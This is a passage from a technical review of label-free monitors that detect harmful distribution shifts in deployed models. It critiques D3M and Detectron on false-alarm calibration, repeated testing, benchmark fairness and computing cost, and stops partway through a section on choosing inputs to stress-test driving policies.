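Batches of 10 come close to that limit. In the example, the highest of 5,000 draws is 0.8 on 49% of familiar batches, 0.9 on 48% and 1.0 on 3%. The 90th percentile is therefore 0.9, and the false positive rate depends on how the test treats a new batch that scores exactly 0.9.

In the main text of the D3M paper, the alarm sounds when the rate is greater than *or equal to* the threshold, but the idealised algorithm in the appendix requires a strictly greater rate. With batches of 10, the first rule raises a false alarm on 51% of familiar batches and the second on 3%, whereas the intended figure is 10%. Nguyen and colleagues use the first rule on their project page and state that it keeps the false positive rate within α, but ties between the rate and the threshold can push the false positive rate above α.

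A tester can deal with ties by ranking the new batch among the calibration batches:

p = (1 + number of calibration rates at least as high as the new one) / (T + 1).

The alarm sounds if p ≤ α. Because ties count against an alarm, the false positive rate cannot exceed α when the new batch and the calibration batches are sampled independently from the same population. But this rule cannot make the test more sensitive on small batches. In the example, the alarm would sound only when at least one sampled model disagrees with the base model on all ten inputs. If the average probability of disagreement rose from 0.30 to 0.40, the alarm would sound on about 41% of batches.

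### Separate draws and shared draws

With separate draws, the maximum rises by about as much as the average uncertainty. If p̄ rises from 0.30 to 0.35 in batches of 100, the average maximum rises from 0.47 to 0.53. A tester could get much the same alarm by averaging the base model's confidence over the batch, without the extra noise from picking a maximum.

The published code for VBLL, the last layer that D3M uses, matches the formulas. Its function for computing logits returns a separate normal distribution for each input, so each input's logits are sampled independently. Unless D3M's own sampling routine differs from the description in its paper, the winning labels may not all come from a single model.

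The same code also holds the distribution of the last layer's weights. A tester could draw one set of weights from it, apply that set to every input in the batch and take the most probable class for each input, so that each draw would be one consistent model. This would not take much more computation than drawing logits separately for each input. For D3M's hospital model, with 128 features and two classes, 5,000 draws of the weights need about 1.3 million random numbers, compared with 1 million for drawing logits separately for 100 patients.

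The choice between shared and separate draws matters most when similar inputs change label together. Suppose 30% of weight draws reverse the output for a whole group of similar patients, while the other 70% leave it unchanged. On a batch of 1,000 patients from this group, shared draws quickly find a plausible model that contradicts the base model on every patient, so the maximum disagreement is 100%. With separate draws, the maximum is 35%, the same as for a batch of unrelated borderline cases. The average disagreement is 30% with either method, so only the maximum from shared draws reveals that such a model exists.

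Shared draws might also reduce the need for random labels. The runs without random labels reached a maximum of only about 5%. If those runs drew logits separately, shared draws could reach higher rates, though it is unclear how much higher, because one unusual set of weights could reverse the predictions on many similar inputs at once.

### Testing every week

A false positive rate of 10% applies to a single test. A hospital that tests a new batch every week runs 52 tests a year and should expect about five false alarms even if its patients never change. It has a 0.4% chance of getting through the year without one. Daily tests at α = 0.05 would give about 18 false alarms a year.

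These are averages over many possible calibrations. A hospital uses the same threshold for all 52 tests, so an unlucky one gives it too many false alarms all year. If its true false-alarm rate is 19% instead of 10%, it can expect about ten false alarms that year.

PyPI's *Bayesian D-PDDM* page describes an earlier software package for the same approach. Its instructions tell users to run the test periodically on new batches and describe an alarm as a cue to investigate. The instructions mention no correction for repeated tests.

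The simplest correction divides the allowance among the tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 10%, each weekly test can use α = 0.10/52, or about 0.2%. With the ranking rule, this requires at least 519 calibration batches, and several thousand would be better for estimating such an extreme threshold. With the higher threshold, the monitor also misses more harmful shifts. The correction covers only one year. A monitor with no planned end date would have to use ever smaller values of α, so it would become less sensitive the longer it ran.

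Another drawback of batch tests for continuous use is that the tester has to choose the batch size in advance, without knowing how much data it will take to detect a future shift. Adding more patients to an inconclusive batch and testing again creates another opportunity for a false alarm.

### Sequential tests

A *sequential test* accumulates evidence as data arrive and accounts for the results being checked at every step. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts a 2022 test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that needed a label for every prediction. It replaces the labels with a second model that predicts how large the first model's errors are.

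Such predictions can be poor, so the method uses them only to sort inputs into two groups. On labelled familiar data, the tester looks for a cut-off such that most inputs with a predicted error above it really do have large errors. After release, the monitor tracks the share of inputs above the cut-off. It sounds the alarm when

F − a − w_t − w_n > b + w_n + ε_tol.

Here F is the share of all new inputs flagged so far, a is the share of the labelled data flagged wrongly, and b is the share of the labelled data with large errors. The tester chooses ε_tol, the acceptable rise in errors. The margin w_t allows for sampling error in the new data, and w_n allows for it in the labelled data. The margin w_t comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of confidence intervals that are all correct at once with a stated probability, however long the series runs. This lets the method limit the chance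 of *ever* raising a false alarm.

The guarantee can require a lot of labelled data. Suppose 10% of familiar cases have large errors, the monitor wrongly flags 2%, the tolerance is 2 points, and the share of flagged cases doubles from 10% to 20%. The alarm then sounds only if the margins total less than 6 points. With 1,000 labelled cases and a 2.5% error allowance for each bound, the two w_n margins alone total 8.6 points, so the alarm never sounds. With 10,000 labelled cases, they total 2.7 points, so the alarm can sound.

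The guarantee also assumes that wrongly flagged inputs don't make up a larger share of the new data than of the familiar data. An influx of patients who look hard to predict but whose forecasts turn out right would violate this assumption. Amoukou and colleagues tested this on four data sets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, by removing most of the training data for some subgroups and then gradually reintroducing those subgroups. The predicted errors explained less than 30% of the variation in the real ones. Even so, the proportion of flags that were wrong stayed below 25% in almost all the shifted data, though it sometimes reached 40%.

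Because F covers everything since release, a long quiet period can delay an alarm. Suppose large errors double from 10% to 20% of cases after 50 normal weeks. The running average then takes more than 12 weeks to pass 12%, even before allowing for the margins.

The method needs a score that tends to be higher where errors are larger, and Amoukou and colleagues note that the score doesn't have to come from a model that predicts errors. The share of candidate models that disagree with the base model on an input could be used instead, if a check on labelled familiar data confirms that this share tends to rise with error.

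### Betting against no change

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, control a different quantity, the *average run length*, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm. A weekly test at α = 0.10 has an average run length of ten weeks.

Their monitor works like a betting game. Before each observation, a bettor picks a score f that should be higher if the data have changed. The return r is the score of the new observation minus the average score of a stored calibration set. If nothing has changed, the returns average about zero and no strategy can be expected to make money. One version of the monitor adds a new unit of money at every observation and tracks the total:

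M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) · (1 + λ_t · r_t), starting from M₀ = 0,

where λ_t is the size of the bet. The alarm sounds when M reaches a limit chosen by the tester, and that limit is also the guaranteed minimum for the average run length. The guarantee is exact if the tester knows the true average score on familiar data. With a calibration set it holds only approximately, and improves as the set grows.

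Disagreement could serve as the score, although Zhou and colleagues do not try this. Let f be the share of candidate models that contradict the base model on an input, which averages 0.30 on familiar inputs, and let λ be 0.5. M updates after each input, so there is no batch size to choose. If every familiar input scored exactly 0.30, M would grow by 1 each time and reach an alarm limit of 10,000 after 10,000 inputs. If every input after a shift scored 0.40, M would also grow by about 5% each time, on top of the 1, and reach the limit within about 130 inputs.

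Zhou and colleagues report that calibration sets of only 30 observations kept the average run length under control, but an individual hospital can still get a false alarm much sooner than average. In the same example, suppose 30 calibration patients happen to average 0.26 instead of 0.30, an ordinary sampling error if scores vary by 0.2. M then reaches 10,000 after about 270 familiar inputs. If they happen to average 0.34, M levels off near 50 and never triggers an alarm. Long runs in the second case keep the average high despite early false alarms in the first. This example uses a constant bet, while Zhou and colleagues use bets that adapt to the data, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't measure it for their software.

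The paper focuses mainly on adaptive scores, which change as evidence accumulates. On three real data sets of text and images, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, these scores detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false alarm level. But the monitors respond to any change in the data, harmful or not. A disagreement score would restrict them to changes that affect the model's outputs.

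Prinster and colleagues proposed weighted conformal test martingales in 2025 to separate harmless changes from harmful ones. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, they adapt to mild covariate shifts and then classify harmful changes as either extreme covariate shifts or changes in the correct labels. That classification can't work on inputs alone. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests directly whether a model's expected loss has risen too far above its normal level, while limiting the chance of a false alarm. Prediction-powered inference, the technique in its title, generally combines many predicted labels with a few true ones, which could suit a hospital that learns some outcomes late.

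The guarantees in Amoukou et al. and Zhou et al. both assume that observations are independent. A hospital that updates every inpatient's forecast daily sees many of the same patients on consecutive days, so one unusual group can push up the evidence for a week. Counting each patient once, at admission, would reduce the problem.

### When the familiar data are too few or unrepresentative

In the hospital experiment, Nguyen and colleagues validated on the 17,208 patients from the second half of 2017 and tested batches of 200. Those patients fill only 86 batches without overlap, so 1,000 calibration batches have to reuse patients many times. Increasing T does not add patients, so the threshold settles on the right value for the ones already in the set, which may be wrong for the population they came from.

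The size of this error depends mainly on the number of held-out patients. Suppose the probability of disagreement averages 0.30 and varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.2. The tester uses batches of 100 and wants a false positive rate of 10%. With 100 held-out patients, a sampling error of one standard error in either direction changes the real rate to roughly 2% or 33%. With 10,000, it changes the rate to about 9% or 12%.

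Held-out data can also be plentiful but unsuitable. Calibrating on the training examples usually sets the threshold too low, because networks tend to be more confident on inputs they trained on. Familiar patients from one summer don't show how much disagreement a normal winter produces. Random batches drawn from a whole year vary less than real weekly batches, because each one mixes all seasons and wards. In the example with 100 patients per batch, if normal weekly changes add variation with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points to the average disagreement, the false positive rate rises from 10% to 21%.

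A tester can reduce this last problem by calibrating on intact past weeks instead of random mixtures. However, half a year has only 26 weeks, too few to set a 1% threshold, so the hospital has to collect a longer history or accept more false alarms.

### Checking the false positive rate before release

Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking a finished monitor on familiar data not used in training or calibration. If the alarm sounds too often, they suggest increasing T or changing the settings. Increasing T helps only if the calibration had too few rounds, and it can't make up for too few patients.

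The check also needs plenty of data. With 100 separate familiar batches, the tester can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 10% only if the alarm sounds on four or fewer. At 100 patients per batch, this takes 10,000 patients beyond those used for calibration. Ideally, they come from a later period than the calibration data, one in which labels have since confirmed that the model was still accurate. The tester can then see how the alarm responds to ordinary change.

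Repeating the check after every adjustment makes it less reliable. Suppose a monitor passes if it raises fewer than 10 false alarms in 100 batches. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 10% passes 45% of the time, and one with a true rate of 15% passes about 6% of the time. A tester who keeps retraining and retesting will eventually see a version pass, even if every version has a rate of 15%. The final version therefore needs one more test on fresh data.

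The same selection affects D3M's published detection rates. Nguyen and colleagues repeated training and calibration until ten runs had a measured false positive rate below 10%, and averaged only those ten. They state that some runs failed, but do not give the number in their description of the procedure. A hospital that trains and calibrates D3M once cannot be sure that its run would meet the same limit.

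## Judging how well the detectors work

Calibration limits how often a monitor raises an alarm on familiar data, but only experiments can show how often it does so after a harmful change. The main tests of Detectron and D3M use the same three data sets, and Rahul Krishnan of the University of Toronto is an author of both papers.

### The shared benchmarks

The UCI Heart Disease data cover 920 patients from Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and a veterans' hospital in Long Beach, California. A model uses nine facts about each patient, such as age, cholesterol and type of chest pain, to predict whether the patient has heart disease. The patients from Cleveland and Hungary are the familiar ones, and those from Switzerland and Long Beach are the shifted ones. Ginsberg and colleagues used 358 familiar patients for training, 120 for validation and 119 for testing, which leaves only 323 shifted patients.

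CIFAR-10 has 60,000 photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and airplanes. CIFAR-10.1 has 2,000 more, collected in almost the same way, but many models do slightly worse on them. Camelyon17 has 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue, and the task is to detect cancer at the centre of each. Models train on images from three hospitals and are tested on images from another, where staff stain and scan the slides differently.

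Nguyen and colleagues measured how much accuracy their base models lost on each shift.

| Data set | Accuracy on familiar data | Loss on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 76% | 11 points |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 70% | 13 points |
| Camelyon17 | 94% | 5 points |

All three shifts are therefore harmful, and a good monitor should raise an alarm on as many shifted batches as possible. Both teams drew 100 shifted batches of each size and counted the alarms.

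### Detection rates on small batches

Some competing methods use only the inputs. The *classifier two-sample test* trains a new classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, and reports a shift if it beats guessing on held-out examples. *Deep-kernel MMD* learns a measure of similarity and checks whether the old and new inputs differ more than two random halves of the pooled data would. *H-divergence* fits a density model to each set and to their mixture, then checks whether the mixture is harder to fit than the easier of the two sets.

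Other methods also use the base model or networks like it. *Black box shift detection* compares the class probabilities that the base model gives to old and new inputs. *Relative Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input's features lie from those of the known classes, after allowing for how unusual the input is in general. Ginsberg and colleagues also tested ordinary deep ensembles, using either the entropy of their averaged probabilities or how often their members disagree.

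The table gives the percentage of shifted batches that set off an alarm, for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs in that order. All rows except the last come from Ginsberg and colleagues.

| Method | False positive rate allowed | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier two-sample test | 5% | 15 / 51 / 98 | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 |
| Deep-kernel MMD | 5% | 9 / 12 / 27 | 24 / 10 / 5 | 42 / 62 / 69 |
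| H-divergence | 5% | 15 / 26 / 37 | 2 / 5 / 4 | 3 / 7 / 23 |
| Black box shift detection | 5% | 13 / 22 / 46 | 7 / 5 / 12 | 16 / 38 / 87 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 5% | 11 / 36 / 66 | 5 / 3 / 4 | 16 / 40 / 89 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 5% | 13 / 32 / 64 | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 |
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 5% | 2 / 0 / 32 | 23 / 40 / 74 | 10 / 11 / 13 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 5% | 24 / 57 / 82 | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 |
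| Detectron, entropy | 5% | 45 / 88 / 100 | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 |
| D3M | 10% | 38 / 25 / 69 | 40 / 45 / 74 | 89 / 93 / 99 |

The results on photographs are the strongest evidence for comparing models instead of inputs. CIFAR-10.1 looks so much like CIFAR-10 that five of the seven competing methods detect the shift in 12% or less of the batches of 50, which in most cases is barely more than chance. Detectron, D3M and the deep ensembles detect it in 68% or more.

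On Camelyon17, counting disagreements among the members of an ordinary ensemble detects only 13% of batches of 50 images from the new hospital, because the members rarely disagree more on those images than on familiar ones. Detectron trains its candidates to disagree, and counting their disagreements detects 96%.

### How much D3M's results vary

Nguyen and colleagues retrained and recalibrated D3M ten times and also tested it on larger batches. The table gives the mean detection rate and the standard deviation across runs, in percentage points.

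| Batch size | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 ± 19 | 40 ± 10 | 89 ± 20 |
| 20 | 25 ± 28 | 45 ± 10 | 93 ± 5 |
| 50 | 69 ± 33 | 74 ± 12 | 99 ± 2 |
| 100 | 93 ± 10 | 91 ± 11 | 100 ± 0 |
| 200 | 99 ± 1 | 99 ± 1 | 100 ± 0 |

A spread of 33 points is very large. Five runs that caught every batch and five that caught 38% would give almost exactly the result for 50 heart patients. If every run had the same true detection rate, testing each on 100 batches would give a spread of only about 5 points. Most of the variation must therefore come from training and calibration, so a hospital that sets up D3M once could get a good monitor or a poor one. With this much variation, the drop from 38% to 25% between batches of 10 and 20 could easily be chance.

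Ginsberg and colleagues report error margins of at most 5 points, but they are standard errors from testing 100 batches against one base model. These margins don't include the variation between training runs, so they don't show that Detectron is more stable than D3M.

At 200 inputs, D3M is almost perfect on all three data sets. In the conference version, Nguyen and colleagues write that D3M matches the strongest competitors at 100 and 200 inputs, but the table they cite contains only D3M. Simpler methods also do well on batches of this size. On the heart-disease data, Ginsberg and colleagues found that the classifier two-sample test caught up with Detectron at 40 patients, and deep ensembles, black box shift detection and the Mahalanobis method did so at 100.

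The large heart-disease batches also reuse the same 323 shifted patients. One hundred batches of 200 include each patient about 62 times on average. The 99% detection rate shows that D3M can tell these patients from the familiar ones, but it is little evidence of how well D3M would detect patients from a fifth hospital.

### Why the comparison favours D3M

The D3M paper takes its figures for Detectron and six competing methods from the Detectron paper. All 63 detection rates and their margins are identical. According to the caption, the table's figures are means and standard deviations over ten runs, but this is true only of the D3M row. More importantly, Ginsberg and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of 5%, while Nguyen and colleagues allowed 10% for D3M.

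A looser limit on the false positive rate lowers the alarm threshold, so it also raises the detection rate. A rough estimate of the increase assumes that disagreement on familiar and shifted batches follows two bell curves of equal width. At a false positive rate of 10%, Detectron's detection rate on ten heart patients would then rise from 24% to about 37%, almost the same as D3M's 38%. On ten photographs, it would rise from 37% to about 51%, well above D3M's 40%. These are the two clearest cases in which D3M appears to beat the disagreement version of Detectron. The estimate is crude for small batches, where disagreement rates move in large steps.

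Neither limit is exact. Detectron's threshold comes from 100 calibration rounds, so its actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%, even if the rounds are independent. D3M's actual rate may be somewhat below 10%, because Nguyen and colleagues kept only runs that passed a check.

The D3M paper also leaves out the entropy version of Detectron, which Ginsberg and colleagues recommend for the highest detection rate. Even at the stricter limit, this version beats D3M in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is batches of ten photographs, where its detection rate is 35% and D3M's is 40%. On 20 heart patients, its rate is 88% and D3M's is 25%. The disagreement version is closer to D3M in what it measures, which may explain the choice. But a hospital that can keep its training data available needs to know how D3M compares with the best version of Detectron.

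The methods also monitored different base models. On the photographs, Detectron's base model was 87% accurate and D3M's only 70%. On the heart-disease data, Detectron monitored a set of decision trees and D3M a neural network. It is hard to say which method this helps, because a weak base model produces more disagreement on familiar data, which makes an alarm harder to trigger, but may also lose more accuracy when the data shift.

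### Tuning and excluded runs

Nguyen and colleagues tried many settings for D3M in each experiment, looking for those with a consistently low false positive rate on familiar data and the highest detection rate on deteriorated data. The search therefore used examples of the kind of deterioration that D3M was supposed to detect without having seen it.

The final ten runs remove some of the luck in this choice, because settings that did well in the search by chance would probably do worse in new runs. They don't test how well the settings would work on a different shift. A hospital has no examples of next year's patients to tune on. It could tune on an old shift or a simulated one, but its detection rate might then be well below the published figures.

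Detectron has fewer settings to choose, but Ginsberg and colleagues still had to decide how long to train each candidate. They write that a tester may tune this on either familiar or shifted data, so their results may also be somewhat optimistic.

Excluding D3M runs with too many false alarms probably didn't inflate the results. A run with a low alarm threshold raises too many alarms on both familiar and shifted batches, so dropping it should usually lower the average detection rate. But the exclusion means readers can't tell how often D3M exceeds its false-alarm limit.

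Many runs could fail even if D3M works as designed. If every run had a true false positive rate of exactly 10%, and the researchers checked each one on 100 familiar batches, fewer than half would have a measured rate below 10%. The researchers would need about 22 runs to get ten that passed.

Nguyen and colleagues presented D3M in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The version they posted on 4 November 2025, which has the conference footer, keeps the same results, 10% limit, tuning procedure and exclusion rule. In it, they discuss the noisy results on small batches more openly. They also suggest that better features would help, since D3M was most reliable on Camelyon17, where the network had already learned from a large general image collection. This is plausible, but Camelyon17 differs from the other data sets in many other ways.

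### The missing harmless shifts

All three benchmarks contain only harmful shifts. A monitor that raised an alarm at every change in the data would score 100% on them and look better than one that correctly ignored harmless changes. The false positive rates don't correct for this, because both teams measured them on data that had not shifted.

Some evidence suggests that Detectron's disagreements track errors. Ginsberg and colleagues trained up to ten candidates in turn on the photographs. With each new candidate, the base model's accuracy rose on the images where every candidate so far had agreed with it. This happened on both old and new images, so the images that led to disagreement included many that the base model got wrong. This supports using such inputs as probes, but it does not show how Detectron responds to a shift that causes no additional errors.

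Unnecessary alarms can also harm people. Ginsberg and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that uses a model at some sites but withholds it from another because of an alarm. If the model would have worked there, patients lose its benefits. In one of their tests, a model trained on photographs of light-skinned celebrities quickly set off the alarm when given photographs of people with darker skin. They argue that developers should respond to such results by collecting more diverse data.

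### The hospital study

Nguyen and colleagues' study of two-week mortality is the only test of D3M on a shift that appeared harmless. It uses data on more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals from GEMINI (the General Medicine Inpatient Initiative), a research database of Canadian hospital records. The model received about 900 facts per patient, including age, sex, diagnoses, and laboratory results and vital signs from up to 48 hours after admission. The researchers replaced missing values with averages.

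The first experiment tested D3M on data from each half-year between 2018 and 2021, when the model's performance hardly changed. D3M rarely raised an alarm, while deep-kernel MMD and the Mahalanobis method did so more often. This is the best evidence that D3M can ignore some changes that would trigger other monitors.

The second experiment tested a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 as the share of patients over 85 rose from zero to 100% in steps of 20 points. Every method detected the resulting fall in performance, and D3M did about as well as the others, so the experiment doesn't show an advantage for D3M. Replacing young adults with people over 85 is also easy to detect when age is one of the inputs.

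The paper plots the alarm rates for both experiments but does not list the values. The limit on the false positive rate is unclear, because the main text gives 10% for all experiments while the captions of the GEMINI plots give 5%. An appendix describes the change over time as harmful and the change in age as harmless, which is the reverse of the main text and probably a mistake.

Whether the first shift was harmless depends on the measure. D3M's theory defines deterioration as a rise in the error rate, but the hospital study used the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives. That probability can stay the same while the error rate rises. Only about 4% of patients died, so a model that has to answer yes or no may predict survival for nearly everyone. Its error rate would then be close to the death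 rate, which rose from 3.6% in the second half of 2017 to 4.5% in the first half of 2020. By the paper's definition, that increase could count as deterioration.

An average over seven hospitals and half a year can also hide harm to smaller groups, like the harm that Subasri and colleagues found after a change in blood testing. If D3M raised no alarm in such a case, that would count as a success in the GEMINI analysis.

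The GEMINI study was retrospective, though Nguyen and colleagues call it their closest approximation to live use and write that the results suggest D3M is ready for practical deployment. They already had the outcomes, and they classified the change over time as harmless after seeing that performance had held up. They also used cleaned research data. Hospitals often assign final diagnosis codes only after discharge, so a live model might have to work without some of this information. No hospital staff received the alarms, so the study can't show whether the alarms would have come early enough to help or led to useful action.

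### Computing costs

Nguyen and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations that each method needs before release, for batches of 100. The last column gives an estimate of the operations needed for each new batch, which is the number used in calibration divided by the number of rounds, assuming the published settings of 1,000 rounds for D3M and 100 for Detectron.

| Data set and method | Training the base model | Calibration | Total before release | Each new batch (estimate) |
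|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, D3M | 0.23 billion | 9.00 billion | 9.23 billion | 9 million |
| Heart disease, Detectron | 0.15 billion | 18.69 billion | 18.84 billion | 187 million |
| CIFAR-10, D3M | 1.56 quadrillion | 0.13 quadrillion | 1.69 quadrillion | 0.13 trillion |
| CIFAR-10, Detectron | 1.56 quadrillion | over 1.95 quadrillion | over 3.51 quadrillion | over 19.5 trillion |
| Camelyon17, D3M | 12.02 quadrillion | 0.74 quadrillion | 12.76 quadrillion | 0.74 trillion |
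| Camelyon17, Detectron | 12.02 quadrillion | over 11.04 quadrillion | over 23.06 quadrillion | over 110 trillion |

On these figures, D3M needs about half as much computation as Detectron before release. After release, Detectron needs at least 150 times as many operations as D3M for each new batch of images.

These totals leave out D3M's search for good settings, which could cancel its advantage before release. On CIFAR-10, each trial that retrains the network takes about 1.69 quadrillion operations. Two such trials would raise D3M's total to about 5.1 quadrillion, more than the minimum given for Detectron. Trials that change only the temperature take much less computation, because the tester can keep the trained network and repeat only the calibration. The researchers do not say how many settings they tried.

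With frequent monitoring, D3M can save as much computation as tuning uses. If a tester checked one batch of photographs a day, D3M would save about 7 quadrillion operations over a year, enough for four tuning trials with full retraining. The saving matters most when the monitor has to run on a small computer inside a hospital.

The reported running times are harder to use. Nguyen and colleagues put D3M's total time before release at under 5 minutes for the heart-disease data, but their time per calibration round implies about 17 minutes. They report totals of under an hour for Camelyon17 and GEMINI. The search on Camelyon17 needed a graphics processor with at least 80 gigabytes of memory to hold the largest networks.

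### A protocol for a fair evaluation

A fairer test could use much of the same data and software:

1. *Define harm in advance.* The researchers choose an error measure and the smallest increase that matters, such as 2 percentage points, before they look at the shifted data. For a hospital model, they also name the patient groups to check separately.

2. *Give every monitor the same base model.* If a method can't use that model, the researchers report its results separately.

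3. *Keep the test shifts untouched.* They can tune on Swiss heart patients and test on those from Long Beach, or tune on one new Camelyon17 hospital and test on another. Nobody adjusts the settings after seeing the test results.

4. *Include harmless and harmful changes of similar size.* Otherwise a monitor can score well just by measuring how much the inputs have changed. A plot of the alarm rate against the actual rise in errors would also show how each method handles moderate harm.

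5. *Use the same false positive rate.* Reporting results at both 5% and 10% takes little extra work, because the tester can read both thresholds from the same calibration distribution. Fresh familiar batches then show whether each method meets its limit.

6. *Report every run.* This includes runs with too many false alarms, the number of settings tried and the computation spent on them. Each method needs several complete training runs, since testing one trained model on many batches does not show how much the next one would differ.

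7. *Add simpler and newer competitors.* The base model's average confidence is an essential comparison, because D3M's random labels largely measure confidence. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, estimate the performance of two-class models on unlabelled tables of data, which suits the hospital task. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Suitability Filter*, use signs of likely errors in a model's outputs to test whether its accuracy has dropped significantly. The D3M comparison includes neither method.

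8. *Finish with a silent trial.* A hospital runs the monitors on live data and stores each alarm before the outcomes arrive, but staff do not act on the alarms. Two weeks later, the outcomes for each batch begin to show which alarms were right and which harmful changes the monitors missed.

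## Choosing inputs to stress-test a policy

After an alarm on a batch, staff need to know which inputs to check. The tester can use the inputs on which candidate models contradict the base model as probes, then find out which answer was right.

For a policy, there is often no correct answer on file. Nobody has recorded the right steering angle for every situation on the road. The tester therefore needs a *reference policy*, whose actions serve as the standard of comparison, and proceeds as follows:

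1. *Choose the reference policy.* It could be a human demonstrator, or an earlier version of the policy with a good record.

2. *Sample plausible versions of it.* A human driver's records cover only some situations, so the tester samples several models that fit those records and may differ elsewhere. An earlier software version needs no sampling, because the tester can run it directly.

3. *Score each situation.* The score is the share of versions that would act differently from the policy under test. For steering and other continuous actions, it can be the average distance between the actions.

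4. *Remove near-duplicates.* Otherwise the top of the list may be fifty moments from the same junction.

5. *Obtain labels or run the policy.* An expert says what to do in each remaining situation, or a simulator shows what happens when the policy acts.

The score in step 3 uses all the sampled versions, whereas D3M's alarm uses only the one that disagrees most. In the threshold example, the candidate at 0.6 disagrees with the base model only in the upper half of the gap. A tester who tried only the inputs where those two disagree would miss the lower half, where the base model could be just as wrong.

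### Committees and information scores

The idea of labelling inputs where models disagree comes from research on training with few labels. In *Query by committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky trained several models on the same data and chose the input they disagreed on most as the next one to label. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed a committee of two, assuming labels without noise. For each new input, their algorithm draws two models at random from the posterior and requests a label only if their predictions differ. When the model is a single threshold, a label in the middle of the remaining range halves the expected error, so ten such labels reduce it about a thousandfold, while ten labels for random inputs reduce it only about sixfold on average.

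*Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) contrasts committees of randomly sampled models with committees of models chosen to be as far apart as possible. Detectron and QUAM search for divergent models, while D3M samples models.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, score an input by how much its label should reveal about which model is right:

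H[average prediction] − average of H[each model's prediction],

where H is entropy. They call the method BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement). Suppose half the models of a driver are certain that she would brake and half are certain that she would not. The average is evenly split but each model is confident, so the score is one bit, the maximum for two actions. If every model instead gives braking a 50% chance, the score is zero. The models agree that the driver's choice is a coin toss, and watching her once more would not help to choose between them.

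D3M picks labels at random, which would give both situations the same disagreement rate of 50%. These labels can support an alarm, but they are poor for choosing probes, because many of the chosen inputs could be ones on which every model is equally uncertain.

A tester who chooses inputs only by how much information their labels give can also choose the wrong ones. Freund and colleagues describe a task with two unknown thresholds, each of which applies to half the inputs. Labelling an input in the middle of the range still possible for either threshold rules out half the possible pairs. The tester could therefore keep refining one threshold forever and leave the other unknown. Drawing inputs from those that occur in practice prevents this, because the models soon stop disagreeing about the threshold that is nearly known.

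Freund and colleagues also mention an earlier algorithm that generated its own handwriting images as queries, many of which contained no recognisable character. A search for situations to test a policy can fail in the same way, by producing ones that are possible in the simulator but not in the world, so recorded situations are a safer starting point.

Near-duplicates are a problem because BALD assumes that the tester will label one input, retrain, and then choose the next. Retraining a large network after each label takes too long, so users generally take all the highest-scoring inputs at once, as *BatchBALD* (2019) notes. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) uses a remedy that also works for other kinds of input. It converts each test question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks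 a fixed number of questions that are as far from one another as possible. It weights the distances by disagreement, so the more disputed of two similar questions usually stays.

### Are disputed inputs errors?

The best evidence from Detectron is an experiment on photographs. As candidate models disputed more of the images, the base model's accuracy on the remaining images rose. Ginsberg and colleagues ran the experiment 100 times, with 50 images per run, and concluded that the images disputed early were those the base model would have got wrong. They recommend the disagreement rate as the easier of their two measures to interpret.

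The result supports a weaker conclusion, that a tester should expect the disputed images to contain a higher share of errors than a random sample, along with many correct answers. Accuracy on the remaining images rises whenever the base model does worse on the disputed images than on the rest, even if it gets most of the disputed ones right. Suppose it is wrong on 10 of 50 images, and the candidates dispute 15, including 6 of the errors. The base model is right on 9 of the 15 disputed images, but its accuracy on the other 35 is still 89%, up from 80% on all 50.

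### When actions change what happens next

A policy that steers a car affects which inputs it receives next, unlike a classifier that assesses patients one at a time. This changes the choice of probes in several ways.

The policy under test decides which states (situations at one moment) occur. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) cites a result by Ross and Bagnell about policies that learn by copying a demonstrator. If such a policy errs at a rate of ε in the states the demonstrator visits, the number of errors in its own T-step runs can grow with T²ε, because one mistake can lead to an unfamiliar state where further mistakes are likely. For example, if T is 100, ε is 0.1%, and the policy gets every step wrong after its first mistake, it makes almost five errors per run on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no consequences. Probes taken only from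 the demonstrator's runs would miss most of these errors, so the tester should also run the policy in a simulator and score the states it reaches.

Two policies that disagree may both be right, unlike two binary classifiers, because different actions can be equally good. For example, a car may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. To check whether both actions are good, the tester can restart the simulator in the disputed state and run it twice, once with each action, letting the reference policy take over afterwards. If both runs end well, the disagreement is only a difference in style.

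Differences too small to look like disagreement at any one moment can add up. A heading that is half a degree off the reference moves the car 1.7 metres sideways over 200 metres. Comparing positions after several seconds catches this drift, which comparing single actions would miss.

### Tests chosen by several policies

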